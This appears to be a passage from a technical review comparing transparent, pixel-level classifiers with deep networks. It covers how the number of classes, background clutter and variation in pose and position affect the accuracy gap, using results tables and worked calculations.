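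The 100-class and 400-class sets both had 50 training images per class, so a shortage of training images does not explain the change in the gap between them. The comparison with 20 classes is less certain, because that set had 103 training images per class, according to the 2016 paper, and the CNN's 0.5% error on it may amount to only about five mistakes.

Part of the CNN's advantage comes from training its filters on every class, so going from 100 classes to 400 gives them four times as many images. Naive Bayes gains nothing from another class's images. Zheng and colleagues expected their theory to underestimate classifiers like the CNN, and it did. From 20 classes, the 2017 method predicted that the CNN would score 96.1% on 400, below its actual 98.6%. For logistic regression, it predicted 88.2%, 17 points too high. From 100 classes, its predictions for both were within about a point.

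### Handwritten letters in MNIST's format

*EMNIST* (Cohen, Afshar and colleagues, 2017) extends MNIST to letters by converting handwritten digits and letters from the NIST collection to MNIST's format. The paper tests a linear classifier and a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 units. The network is a modest reference for comparison because only its output weights were trained and the rest were random.

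| Set | Classes | Linear | Network | Gap in points | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 | 85.1% | 97.5% | 12.4 | 6.0 |
| Letters | 26 | 55.8% | 85.2% | 29.4 | 3.0 |
| Digits and letters, balanced | 47 | 50.9% | 78.0% | 27.1 | 2.2 |
| All images, some capitals merged with small letters | 47 | 50.5% | 80.9% | 30.4 | 2.6 |
| All images, capitals separate | 62 | 51.8% | 77.6% | 25.8 | 2.1 |

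The accuracy gap more than doubles in percentage points from digits to letters, but the error ratio halves and the log-odds difference falls from 1.9 to 1.5. On Telugu, all three measures rose. The results probably differ because some handwritten letters are ambiguous even to a good classifier, which limits the network's accuracy, whereas the printed Telugu symbols are distinct.

The network most often confused I with L, then G with Q. It recognised 95.8% of the Os but only 65.5% of the Gs. In the sets that mix digits and letters, it also confused the digit 1, lowercase l and lowercase i with one another. Scaling every character to fill the frame makes this worse, because it removes the size difference between capital and lowercase letters.

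The larger number of classes cannot by itself explain the linear classifier's fall from 85% to 56%. If letters were no harder to tell apart than digits, the averaging formula would give an accuracy of at least 0.851^(25/9), or 64%, with 26 classes. This bound is approximate because the classifier does not score each class separately. Some of the remaining drop comes from letters that look alike, and some from merging capitals and small letters into one class, so that a single template has to fit both "G" and "g".

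The last two rows of the table use the same images with different labels. When the merged capitals and small letters were given separate classes, the network's accuracy fell by 3.3 points, while the linear classifier's rose by 1.3, perhaps because each shape now had its own template. The gap narrowed on every measure. Cireşan and colleagues trained a committee of seven CNNs on a similar version of the data, and its accuracy also fell, from 91.8% with 47 classes to 88.1% with 62.

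Partly transparent models are much more accurate on these letters than templates. Brändle and colleagues trained a convolutional logic-gate network that scored 92.7% on the 26 letters and 86.3% on the balanced set, and even their flat networks were about as accurate as MLPs.

### Logic-gate networks with up to 2,000 classes

A logic-gate network with 64,000 gates in its last layer has 32,000 votes per class when there are two classes, but only 32 per class when there are 2,000. Earlier researchers suspected this would make large numbers of classes impractical. Brändle and colleagues tested this suspicion on three kinds of data, using MLPs with three layers of 512 units for comparison.

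The first dataset was synthetic. Each example was a list of 784 bits. Each class fixed between 5 and 40 randomly chosen positions at 0 or 1, and every other bit was random. Each class had 600 examples, regardless of the number of classes.

The MLP's accuracy stayed above 86% up to 100 classes and fell to around 50% at 1,000 to 2,000. The best logic-gate network, with 256,000 gates in each layer, beat every other model up to 300 classes and was still ahead of the MLP at 2,000, although its accuracy also dropped sharply after the first few hundred. Enlarging the earlier layers improved accuracy, but enlarging the output layer from 16,000 gates to 256,000 made no significant difference, so 32 votes per class seem to be enough.

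This data suits Boolean rules very well. A class that fixes 20 bits is an AND-clause with 20 literals, and a random list of bits satisfies it about once in a million. A rule given all the fixed positions could choose, from the classes that an input matches, the one that fixes the most bits. If class sizes are spread evenly from 5 to 40 positions, we calculate that this rule would be right about 92% of the time with 2,000 classes. A readable classifier could therefore handle 2,000 classes of this kind, and the hard part is learning the rules from examples.

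The second dataset combined EMNIST's balanced set with Fashion-MNIST and Kuzushiji-MNIST, giving 67 classes. The results depend on a training setting called the temperature. The network divides its vote totals by this number before turning them into probabilities. A low temperature makes the network overconfident when each class has thousands of votes, while a high one blurs the differences between classes when each has few. The table shows the result for a flat network at a fixed temperature of 10, then the best result at any temperature for each type of network.

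| Classes | MLP | Flat, temperature 10 | Flat, best | Convolutional, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| 4 | 99.1% | 98.6% | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| 11 | 96.2% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 98.0% |
| 27 | 92.4% | 93.2% | 93.3% | 96.9% |
| 67 | 83.5% | 83.4% | 83.4% | 88.3% |

At a temperature of 10, the flat network's accuracy stays within one percentage point of the MLP's for every number of classes. Both lose about 16 points between 2 classes and 67, so adding classes doesn't open a gap between them. A poorly chosen temperature can make a gap appear as classes are added. At a temperature of 100, the flat network is slightly ahead of the MLP with 4 classes but 21 points behind with 67.

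On subsets of ImageNet-32, however, a flat network with 256,000 gates per layer came close to the MLP on up to 100 classes, but no version matched it with more classes. Doubling the number of gates did not significantly help.

Brändle and colleagues suggest two reasons. The synthetic classes are linearly separable, while ImageNet's pictures are noisy and vary a lot within each class. Each output gate can also use only a small share of the larger ImageNet-32 input, as discussed in the previous section. Neither reason directly concerns the number of classes, and both also apply to the subsets with fewer than 100 classes, where the network was nearly as accurate as the MLP. Adding classes must therefore increase the effect of these weaknesses. With more classes, more of them may be similar, differing only in details that the MLP detects slightly better.

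### Ten thousand categories in 2010

Deng, Berg and colleagues studied the effect of similar classes in *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?* (2010), before deep networks became dominant in the field. They tested nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines on 9 million ImageNet pictures in 10,184 categories. These classifiers used hand-built summaries of edges and layout instead of raw pixels.

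The best accuracy fell from 34% with 200 random categories to 6.4% with all 10,184. Deng and colleagues describe this as halving with every tenfold increase in categories, though the two end points imply a somewhat steeper fall, by a factor of about 2.7 per tenfold increase. Accuracy still fell far more slowly than p^(k−1), which would have reached practically zero.

One proposed explanation for the slow decline is that only a few classes are plausible alternatives to the correct one. For a picture of a German shepherd, "husky" is hard to rule out, but most of the thousands of added classes are as easy to rule out as "dishrag".

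Similarity between classes can affect accuracy more than the number of classes does. Accuracy on 200 random categories was more than three times as high as on 134 kinds of fungus. To measure similarity, Deng and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree from general to specific. They defined the distance between two categories as the height of their lowest shared ancestor, so two kinds of sailing boat are closer than a boat and an aircraft. The smaller a dataset's average distance, the lower the accuracy, and the datasets ranked in the same order for all four of their methods.

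Adding categories also changed which method was best, so a method's rank on ten classes is a poor guide to its rank on a thousand. With 200 categories, nearest neighbours did about 10% worse than a linear classifier given the same summaries. With more than 7,000, it did 11–16% better, a difference of only about half a percentage point. The linear classifier learned a separate yes-or-no rule for each category, and most of these rules separated their category from the rest about as well among 7,404 categories as among 200. But with thousands of rules, there is a greater chance that a wrong one gives the highest score. On Telugu the order changed the other way, with nearest neighbours ahead of the linear classifiers at 20 classes and behind logistic regression at 400.

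### Fewer images per class and finer distinctions

Datasets with more classes often have fewer images per class, as CIFAR-100 does, and their classes tend to be more similar. The next table shows how well various comparisons separate these three changes.

| Comparison | Classes | Images per class | Are the added classes closer rivals? | Effect on the gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST digits, small and large sets | 10 in both | 7,000 and 28,000 | no classes added | none (12.4 and 12.5) |
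| Synthetic bits | 2 to 2,000 | constant | no, patterns are random | logic-gate network stays competitive with the MLP |
| Telugu | 100 to 400 | constant | some are, by chance | widens from 14 to 27.5 |
| ImageNet-32 subsets | up to 1,000 | roughly constant | yes | MLP moves ahead beyond about 100 classes |
| EMNIST, capitals merged or separate | 47 and 62 | same images, divided further | yes | narrows from 30.4 to 25.8 |
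| Fungi and random categories | 134 and 200 | similar range | yes, for the fungi | unknown, no deep network |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 10 and 100 | 5,000 and 500 training images | yes | widens from 6.5 to 9.7 against a small CNN |

Only the first row isolates the effect of the number of images per class. Four times as many digit images made no real difference to either the linear classifier or the network, but 7,000 images per class is already plenty, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of a drop from 5,000 to 500. That shortage could hurt a transparent classifier, the deep network it is compared with, or both.

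Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested smaller numbers of images per class, though less directly. They trained fixed-kernel machines on 40,000 ImageNet-32 images, divided among more and more classes, and used the resulting scores to classify other datasets. As the number of classes grew and each class had fewer images, accuracy fell on CIFAR-10 but rose on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. They suggest that CIFAR-10 accuracy fell because fewer of the 40,000 images showed its ten subjects, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of having fewer images per class.

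The Telugu results are the best evidence on class count because they include a strong CNN and keep both the format and the number of training images per class fixed. But a set of 400 symbols contains more similar pairs than a set of 100, so it is hard to separate the effect of more classes from the effect of more similar ones. This is even harder with natural images, where new classes are usually related to the old ones. A cleaner test would compare a random set of 100 ImageNet classes with a closely related set of 100, using equal numbers of images and the same two classifiers.

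## What does background clutter do to a pixel-level rule?

Clutter adds a random amount to a linear score and to every distance used by nearest neighbour. Independent speckle mostly averages out, but the large light and dark patches of a photograph do not. When photographs were placed behind MNIST's digits, error rose from 3% to 23% for one fixed-kernel machine and from about 1% to 5% for a CNN. Boosted trees did far better than the kernel machine, so some pixel-level rules can still work with cluttered backgrounds.

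### What a background adds to a linear score

Scale the pixels to run from 0 to 1, and divide a linear score into an object part and a background part:

score = Σ(object) wᵢxᵢ + Σ wᵢxᵢ + b.

If the background pixels vary independently, each with variance σ², the background part has variance σ²·Σw², summed over the background pixels. This is because multiplying a quantity by w multiplies its variance by w², and the variances of independent quantities add.

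The simplified digit 1 from earlier is a stroke of 40 white pixels, and its template has weights of 1 on the stroke and −0.5 on the 80 pixels beside it. On a black background, the digit scores 40. Replacing the black with independent uniform noise lowers the average score to 20. The noise has a variance of 1/12 per pixel, and Σw² over the 80 pixels is 20, so the score's standard deviation is only 1.3. Noise with no stroke scores 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2, so the stroke is still easy to detect.

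If all 80 pixels instead share one random brightness g, their contributions no longer average out, and the score becomes 40 − 40g, which can be anything from 0 to 40. Its standard deviation is 11.5, nine times as large as before. The score varies this much because the stroke covers exactly the pixels with positive weights, so they can't cancel the background's effect on the pixels with negative weights. Without a stroke, an evenly grey image would always score 0, because the template's weights sum to zero.

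A linear rule could avoid the problem by giving background pixels a weight of zero. On MNIST this is safe for the few pixels near the edge that are blank in every training image, but not for those in the middle, where the same pixel is ink in a 1 and background in a 0. If the object can appear anywhere, no pixel can safely be ignored. An object that fills 100 of 784 pixels and is equally likely to be at any position covers a given pixel in about 13% of images. That pixel needs a nonzero weight to help detect the object in those images, but the weight adds background noise in the other 87%.

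Training settles on a compromise. For a linear rule with squared error and independent noise ε added to the pixels, the average error is

(y − w·x − b)² + σ²·Σw².

The second term is the penalty on large weights that programmers call weight decay, so noise makes a linear rule's weights smaller. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010) found that noise does more for a non-linear network. They trained small networks to restore noisy patches of natural photographs, and the networks learned edge detectors. Weight decay without noise did not produce edge detectors at any of the ten strengths they tried.

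### Nearest neighbour on a noisy background

If two images have independent uniform noise on the same 600 background pixels, the squared difference at each of those pixels averages 1/6, with a standard deviation of about 0.197. Over 600 pixels, the noise adds an average of 600/6 = 100 to the squared distance, with a standard deviation of 0.197 × √600 = 4.8. Since the noise adds about 100 for every stored image, only the variation around 100 can change which image is closest.

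If blocks of 25 pixels share one value, there are only 24 independent differences, each counted 25 times. The average is still 100, but the standard deviation rises to 25 × 0.197 × √24, or about 24.

Suppose a stored image of the wrong digit differs from the test digit in 30 more pixels than a stored image of the right digit does, which puts it 30 units further away. With independent pixels, the noise in the difference between the two distances has a standard deviation of 6.3, so the wrong image comes out closer about once in a million comparisons. With blocks, the standard deviation is 32, and the wrong image comes out closer about once in six. A real search covers thousands of stored images, about nine in ten of which show the wrong digit, and any of them can come out closest because its background happens to match.

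### MNIST digits on new backgrounds

Larochelle, Erhan and colleagues (2007), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Deep Architectures on Problems with Many Factors*, tested these effects by changing MNIST one property at a time. In one set, they rotated the digits by a random angle. In a second, they replaced the background with independent uniform noise, and in a third, with patches from 20 photographs, leaving out patches with little texture. A fourth set combined rotation with photographic backgrounds. Each set had 10,000 images for training, 2,000 for choosing settings and 50,000 for testing. After tuning the kernel machines, they retrained them on all 12,000 training and tuning images.

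Their deep models were two deep belief networks (DBN-1 and DBN-3, with one and three hidden layers) and a stacked autoassociator (SAA-3). The belief networks first learned to model the images without labels, and the autoassociator first learned, layer by layer, to reconstruct its own input. None of the three was a CNN or used the layout of the image.

The table gives error rates in per cent and adds some later results. Those for the linear classifier and the min-max kernel come from *Tunable GMM Kernels* (Li, 2017), and those for the boosted trees from *An Empirical Evaluation of Four Algorithms for Multi-Class Classification* (Li, 2010). The CNN comes from *Evolving Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2017), which used an evolutionary search to choose the network's layers. The CNN's error rates are averages over 30 runs.

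| Classifier | Plain | Rotated | Random background | Photo background | Rotated, photo background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (2017) | 10.0 | 52.0 | 21.1 | 29.3 | 68.6 |
| Gaussian kernel machine (2007) | 3.0 | 11.1 | 14.6 | 22.6 | 55.2 |
| Polynomial kernel machine (2007) | 3.7 | 15.4 | 16.6 | 24.0 | 56.4 |
| Network with one hidden layer (2007) | 4.7 | 18.1 | 20.0 | 27.4 | 62.2 |
| DBN-1 (2007) | 3.9 | 14.7 | 9.8 | 16.2 | 52.2 |
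| SAA-3 (2007) | 3.5 | 10.3 | 11.3 | 23.0 | 51.9 |
| DBN-3 (2007) | 3.1 | 10.3 | 6.7 | 16.3 | 47.4 |
| Boosted trees (2010) | 3.2 | 11.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 44.7 |
| Min-max kernel machine (2017) | 3.6 | 13.4 | 10.9 | 10.5 | 45.4 |
| CNN (2017) | 1.3 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 37.4 |

The figures for the two rotated sets differ from those in the 2007 paper because the researchers later found a mistake in how they had generated those sets and published new results on corrected versions. On the faulty combined set, the deep model SAA-3 led the Gaussian kernel machine by 8.5 points (24.1% error against 32.6%). On the corrected set, the lead is about 3 points.

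Among the 2007 models, new backgrounds widened the accuracy gap much more than rotation did. The Gaussian kernel machine was level with DBN-3 on plain digits and less than a percentage point behind on rotated ones, but it was 8 points behind on random backgrounds and 6 behind on photographic ones. Rotation still raised every model's error by at least 6.8 points. When rotation and new backgrounds were combined, the models' errors ranged from 47% to 62%.

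These deep models are now only of historical interest. Even at the time, Larochelle and colleagues found that DBN-3 did worse than the Gaussian kernel machine on NORB, a set of photographs of toys with varied lighting and clutter. The 2017 CNN is a better reference, so the next table gives each classifier's gap to it in percentage points, with the log-odds difference in brackets.

| Change to the digits | Linear | Gaussian kernel machine | Boosted trees |
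|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 (2.15) | 1.8 (0.88) | 1.9 (0.94) |
| Random background | 17.5 (1.97) | 11.0 (1.52) | 5.9 (1.03) |
| Photo background | 24.7 (2.15) | 18.0 (1.80) | 3.9 (0.66) |
| Rotation | 46.6 (2.93) | 5.7 (0.77) | 6.5 (0.85) |
| Rotation and photo background | 31.2 (1.30) | 17.8 (0.72) | 7.3 (0.30) |

Both kinds of background widen the gap with the CNN in percentage points for all three classifiers. In log-odds, the gap clearly widens only for the Gaussian kernel machine, and photographs double it. The linear classifier already trails the CNN by so much on plain digits that backgrounds leave its log-odds gap about the same. Rotation hurts the linear classifier much more than either background does.

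Newer CNNs do better than this one, with error rates of about 2% on either kind of background and 9% on the combined set. Compared with them, every transparent classifier in the table would have a gap of at least 35 points on the combined set.

### Why trees and one kernel cope better

Li's boosted trees read raw pixels, but putting photographs behind the digits raised their error only from 3.2% to 8.5%. Boosting grows trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by the earlier trees combined. The model is only partly transparent because training ran for up to 10,000 rounds, each adding a tree with 20 end points for nearly every class.

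The min-max kernel gives a clue to why this works. For two images u and v it is

K(u, v) = Σ min(uᵢ, vᵢ)^γ / Σ max(uᵢ, vᵢ)^γ.

Suppose two images share a white stroke pixel of value 1, while a background pixel is 0.5 in one and 0.2 in the other. With γ = 1, their similarity is 1.2/1.5 = 0.8. With γ = 10, it is 0.999, because 0.5 to the tenth power is about 0.001. A high power removes grey backgrounds and keeps white strokes. Tuning γ cut Li's error on photographic backgrounds from 19.2% to 10.5%, though the best setting was chosen on the test images, so the 10.5% is slightly optimistic. A decision tree can get a similar effect by testing whether a pixel is nearly white.

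Both methods probably benefit from an artificial feature of these sets, where the digit tends to be brighter than the background. Objects in ordinary photographs have no such marker. Another of Larochelle's tasks removes it by filling a rectangle with one photograph and its surroundings with another. The classifier must decide whether the rectangle is tall or wide. The Gaussian kernel machine was wrong on 24% of these images and the 2017 CNN on 6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

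### Independent and correlated noise

To test why photographic backgrounds were harder than speckle, Larochelle and colleagues made six more sets of digits, with background noise ranging from independent pixels to smooth patches. Each pixel's brightness had the same uniform distribution in all six sets, so only the correlation between neighbouring pixels changed. As the correlation increased, errors rose for the Gaussian kernel machine and for the deep models, SAA-3 and DBN-3, and the deep models' relative advantage shrank.

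Li ran transparent classifiers on the same sets. The table gives their error rates at the two extremes.

| Classifier | Independent noise | Most correlated noise |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 21.3% | 39.7% |
| Gaussian kernel machine | 14.7% | 33.2% |
| Min-max kernel machine | 11.9% | 14.8% |
| Boosted trees | 10.1% | 11.7% |

The linear classifier's error nearly doubled and the Gaussian kernel machine's more than doubled, as expected from the variance calculations. The trees' error rose only slightly, and with only 2,000 test images, that rise could be due to chance.

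### MNIST and SVHN

MNIST and SVHN have the same ten digits and similar numbers of training images, but simple classifiers do far worse on SVHN's house numbers. The accuracy of Park and colleagues' logic-gate networks falls 22 points from MNIST to SVHN. In Rohlfs's tests, the linear classifier loses 67 points and the CNNs only about one, so the gap between them grows from 7 points to about 73, the error ratio from 6 to 28 and the log-odds difference from 1.8 to 4.7. The comparison slightly favours the CNN on SVHN, because the CNN there was ResNet-18, which is larger than the LeNet-5 used on MNIST.

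Unlike MNIST, SVHN has colour and textured backgrounds, parts of neighbouring digits often appear at the sides, and the digits are less carefully aligned. A house number can also be light on a dark wall or dark on a light one, which is especially hard for a template. If a light 3 on a grey wall raises the score for "3" by some amount, a dark 3 of equal contrast lowers it by the same amount. With equal numbers of both, the template gains nothing on average from the digit's shape. A nearest-neighbour classifier can store both versions, and a decision tree can branch on the brightness of the wall.

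In Larochelle's digits, putting photographs behind MNIST digits lowered a linear classifier's accuracy by 19 points, while Rohlfs's classifier lost 67 points between MNIST and SVHN. As a rough estimate, if SVHN's backgrounds were as distracting as those photographs, they would account for under a third of the 67-point drop by themselves. But the effects of backgrounds and other changes may not add up, because clutter does more damage when the digit also moves. Pasting centred MNIST digits onto blank patches of SVHN's walls, then adding colour, neighbouring digits and shifts one at a time, would separate these effects.

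### Backgrounds in ImageNet

ImageNet's objects vary much more in size and surroundings. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* compares its 1,000 categories on eight properties. Three of these, computed from the images, are the object's size in the picture, the number of instances and the amount of clutter, and the categories range widely on all three. A small object leaves most of the pixels, and potentially most of Σw², to the background.

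Some early categories, such as "New Zealand beach", had no clear boundary between object and background. The organisers removed them in 2011, when they introduced a task that required algorithms to locate the object. They designed the task partly to test whether algorithms had learned the object itself or only its usual surroundings.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured how much an image's background reveals about its class. They grouped ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish, to make ImageNet-9, which has 5,045 training and 450 test images per class. They then cut objects out of their pictures and put them on other backgrounds. Networks trained on backgrounds alone correctly classified about 40–50% of images, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of the background-only images contained a black silhouette that could reveal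 the object's shape, but the result also held when they covered the object's whole box with tiles of background.

The next table compares two copies of the CNN ResNet-50, one trained on all the ImageNet pictures from the nine groups and the other on the full ImageNet.

| Test images | Trained on nine groups | Trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Background only | 43.6% | 17.8% |
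| Object on a background from its own class | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6% | 76.3% |

The last two rows give the fair comparison because their images contain the same traces of cutting and pasting. A misleading background lowers the first network's accuracy by 14 points and the second's by 6. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why training on the full ImageNet reduced the dependence on backgrounds. Neither its finer classes nor its larger number of images seemed to be the reason.

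Networks trained on ImageNet-9 labelled about 35% of the test images correctly with the original background but incorrectly with a random one. When the background was chosen to be as misleading as possible, 87.5% of objects could be mistaken for the background's class. Training on random backgrounds made a network 17 percentage points more accurate on such images, but less accurate on the originals, where the background is a useful clue. Across all the networks tested, those that were more accurate on ordinary images also tended to handle changed backgrounds better.

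### When the background helps

The variance formula leaves out the background's value as a clue to the class. If the average background differs between two classes by δᵢ at pixel i, the background part of a linear score differs by Σwᵢδᵢ on average. Setting those weights to zero would remove the background noise, but it would also remove this difference, which can help tell the classes apart.

Suppose a rule tells aircraft from ships by averaging the brightness of 600 background pixels. Each pixel has a mean brightness of 0.6 behind aircraft and 0.5 behind ships, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in both cases. If the pixels varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of only 0.01, and the rule would almost never confuse the two classes. If all the pixels in a background shared one brightness, the standard deviation would stay at 0.25, and the rule would be right only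 about 58% of the time. Real photographs lie between these extremes, so a single brightness clue is weak, but a template can combine many such clues from different colours and positions.

Transparent classifiers may already depend on background clues. The accuracy of Rohlfs's linear classifier on CIFAR-10 fell by only about 5 points when he reduced the test images to 4 by 4 pixels, which leaves little except broad areas of colour. Some of that colour belongs to the objects, so the result does not show how much of the accuracy comes from backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues tested only deep networks. Running a linear classifier and a set of boosted trees on their background-only and mixed images would show whether clutter lowers the accuracy of transparent classifiers more than familiar backgrounds raise it.

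## What does variation within a class do to a pixel-level rule?

Changes in an object's position, size and pose can make a pixel-level rule little more accurate than guessing, even with only a few classes. In a five-class test on plain backgrounds, a linear classifier on raw pixels was nearly perfect when the objects barely varied. When they varied widely, its accuracy fell to about 30%, compared with 20% for guessing, while the best CNNs remained as accurate as people.

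### Two kinds of variation

Pictures with the same label can differ because one object looks different as it moves, grows, tilts or turns, like the shifted stroke and the rotated digits in earlier sections. They can also differ because they show different objects. A racing car and a van are both cars, but they look different even from the same angle and distance.

Changes of position, size and tilt follow the same simple geometry for every object, so a fixed formula can sometimes undo them, as deslanting does for handwritten digits. Turning an object to show another side is harder to undo because it reveals surfaces that were hidden. No formula turns a racing car into a van, so a classifier has to learn from examples that both are cars.

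### One template for two horses

Suppose a simplified picture of a horse has the body in the middle and two pixels, L and R, at the upper left and upper right. A horse facing left has its head at L, so (L, R) is (1, 0). A horse facing right gives (0, 1). The average of the two is (0.5, 0.5), a horse with a faint head at each end.

Used as a template, this average gives each real horse a score of 0.5. A bench with a raised arm at each end is (1, 1) and scores 1, higher than either horse. A table with nothing at either end is (0, 0) and scores 0.

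No other weights solve the problem. A linear rule that accepts both horses and rejects the bench and the table needs weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b such that

- w₁ + b > 0 (horse facing left)
- w₂ + b > 0 (horse facing right)
- w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 (bench)
- b < 0 (table).

Adding the first two lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the last two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. These cannot both be true. This is the XOR problem, one of the two labellings of a square's corners that Cover's formula does not count.

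Two templates are enough if one scores L − R − 0.5, the other scores R − L − 0.5, and the rule outputs "horse" when either score is positive. Separate templates for capital and small letters may have helped the linear classifier on EMNIST in the same way.

Photographs have many more pixels, so a linear rule can often use some other clue, such as brown above green. But variation in which way objects face still limits the clues it can use. If the training set includes the mirror image of every image, the usual training objectives have a best template that is symmetric from left to right. On CIFAR-10, such a template can use only the sums of mirrored pixel pairs, which reduces 3,072 inputs to 1,536.

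### How combinations multiply

Nearest neighbour handles the two horses easily if it has stored one of each. A decision tree can test whether L is bright and then whether R is bright, and a Tsetlin machine can use the clauses "L and not R" and "R and not L". The tree is easy to write down but harder to learn, because ordinary tree training chooses the test that best separates the classes immediately. With equal numbers of all four pictures, testing either pixel first leaves each side half horses, so neither test separates the classes at all.

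The larger problem is the number of cases. Suppose an object can vary in horizontal position, vertical position, size, tilt and viewing angle, and each of these has 10 settings different enough to need their own example. One object then needs 100,000 (10⁵) stored images, and 16 different cars need 1.6 million. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class. A tree that gives each of the 100,000 combinations its own end point needs at least 17 questions on its longest path, and it needs training images for every end point.

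These counts depend strongly on how much change the classifier tolerates. If each stored image covers twice the range for every kind of change, each kind needs only five settings, and the total is 5⁵, or 3,125. Blurring images or using a better distance measure can therefore greatly reduce the number of examples needed. A classifier that could learn the five kinds of change separately would need only 50 settings at the original range, because the settings would add up instead of multiplying.

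### Caltech-101 and the cars-and-planes test

Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008), in *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, showed that a dataset can have many classes and still contain little variation within each. They built a simple model of V1, the first area of the cortex to process images. It applies 96 fixed filters, which respond to stripes at 16 orientations and six spacings, and limits each response to between 0 and 1. It then adjusts the responses for local contrast, shrinks each filter's output to 30 by 30 values and passes the results to a linear classifier. The model is partly transparent, since the filters have a known form and training affects only the final steps. It has no special mechanism for handling changes in position, size or pose.

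They first tested it on Caltech-101, which has 9,144 photographs in 101 object categories and one background category, so random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time.

| Inputs to the linear classifier | 15 training images per category | 30 training images per category |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grey pixels | 16.1% | 17.3% |
| V1-like model | 61% | 67% |

The V1-like model matched or beat five leading systems of the time. Pinto and colleagues then gave it a seemingly much easier task, telling cars from planes. They rendered pictures from a handful of three-dimensional models and gradually increased the variation in position, size and pose. Accuracy fell quickly and eventually reached 50%, the same as guessing.

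A shortage of training images does not explain the failure. The main test used 100 per category, and raising that to 1,530 improved accuracy by only 2.7% at the fourth level of variation, on a background of white noise. The number of classes does not explain it either, because the model had coped with 102 categories and failed with two. The accuracy gap may therefore be smaller on many classes of similarly posed objects than on two classes of freely posed ones.

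Caltech-101 was easier partly because people had composed its photographs, so the objects tended to appear in similar places and poses. Its backgrounds also differed between categories, which gave the model another clue. The backgrounds in the cars-and-planes test gave no such clue, but the lack of one cannot explain why accuracy kept falling as the objects varied more.

### What average images reveal

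Averaging all the pictures in a class shows how well they line up. If a horse's back is always in the same place, it stays sharp in the average. If a dark line two pixels wide is equally likely to be anywhere within a 20-pixel range, the average keeps only about a tenth of its contrast at each point.

"ImageNet: A Large-Scale Hierarchical Image Database" (2009) measured variation within a class by averaging its images. For each of four animal categories found in both ImageNet and Caltech-101, the paper averaged equal numbers of images from each dataset. It then shrank the averages to 32 by 32 pixels and compared their file sizes after lossless compression. A blurrier average contains less detail and makes a smaller file. ImageNet's averages were blurrier and their files smaller, so its images were less alike, pixel by pixel.

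Equal numbers of images matter here because random differences between images cancel out as more of them go into the average. The result fits the high accuracy of simple models on Caltech-101, but it covers only four categories and does not separate the effects of pose, differences between individual animals and varied backgrounds, all of which blur an average. A sharp average does not guarantee that one template will work, since horses standing in the same place, some facing left and others right, can produce a sharp picture with two heads.

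### Tests with graded variation

Later tests compared raw pixels with other models as the variation increased in steps. In *Comparing State-of-the-Art Visual Features on Invariant Object Recognition Tasks*, Pinto, Barhomi and colleagues repeated the cars-and-planes test at seven levels of variation, with 150 training images per class and a different natural scene behind each object. The objects did not vary at level 0, but by level 6 they could shift by up to 60% horizontally and 120% vertically, change size by 60%, and rotate by 90 degrees both in the picture plane and in depth. They chose the steps so that each kind of change altered the pixels by about the same amount on average.

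Five hand-designed sets of features had all beaten raw pixels on Caltech-101. On the new test, several did worse than the V1-like model, and some did worse than raw pixels. One, which combined local features over nearby positions and sizes, clearly beat both the V1-like model and raw pixels. The ranking stayed nearly the same when the test used new images, other objects, four classes or three times as many training images.

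Shifts in position seem to have lowered accuracy the most. To keep the task moderately hard without them, Pinto and colleagues had to raise the other changes to level 6. Without changes in size, level 3 was enough. In another test, they set each kind of change so that it alone lowered the accuracy of raw pixels by 10 points. Most of the other features lost the least accuracy from shifts in position and more from rotation in depth.

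Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues (2015) compared raw pixels, deep networks and people in *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition*. They rendered planes, animals, cars, motorcycles and ships at seven levels of variation, on plain grey or natural backgrounds. They trained a linear classifier on 300 images per category, using either raw grey pixels or the outputs of one of eight CNNs that other groups had already trained on large collections of photographs. People saw each picture for 25 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise, and pressed a key for its category.

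*Feedforward object-vision models only tolerate small image variations compared to human* (Ghodrati, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar test that included a two-class version. *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) uses 5,760 images of 64 objects in eight categories, always on natural scenes. In the hardest set, objects could appear anywhere in the frame, at any rotation and at very different sizes. An earlier paper by Yamins, Hong and colleagues, *Hierarchical Modular Optimization of Convolutional Networks Achieves Representations Similar to Macaque IT*, reports results on the same images.

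| Test | Guessing | Raw pixels, little or no variation | Raw pixels, most variation | Comparison at most variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kheradpisheh and colleagues, plain background | 20% | nearly perfect | about 30% | the best CNNs match people |
| Kheradpisheh and colleagues, natural background | 20% | better than most of the CNNs | about 20% | two CNNs match people |
| Ghodrati and colleagues, cars and animals, plain background | 50% | close to people | about 60% | people do about as well as with no variation |
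| Yamins and colleagues, natural background | 12.5% | close to people | near guessing | a deep CNN is close to the average person |

In all four rows, raw pixels are competitive at the lowest level of variation and close to guessing at the highest. On plain backgrounds, the accuracy of people and of nearly all the CNNs that Kheradpisheh and colleagues tested barely changed as variation increased, so the gap grew mainly because the pixel rule got worse. Natural backgrounds lowered people's accuracy too, by 10% with no variation and by 25% with the most.

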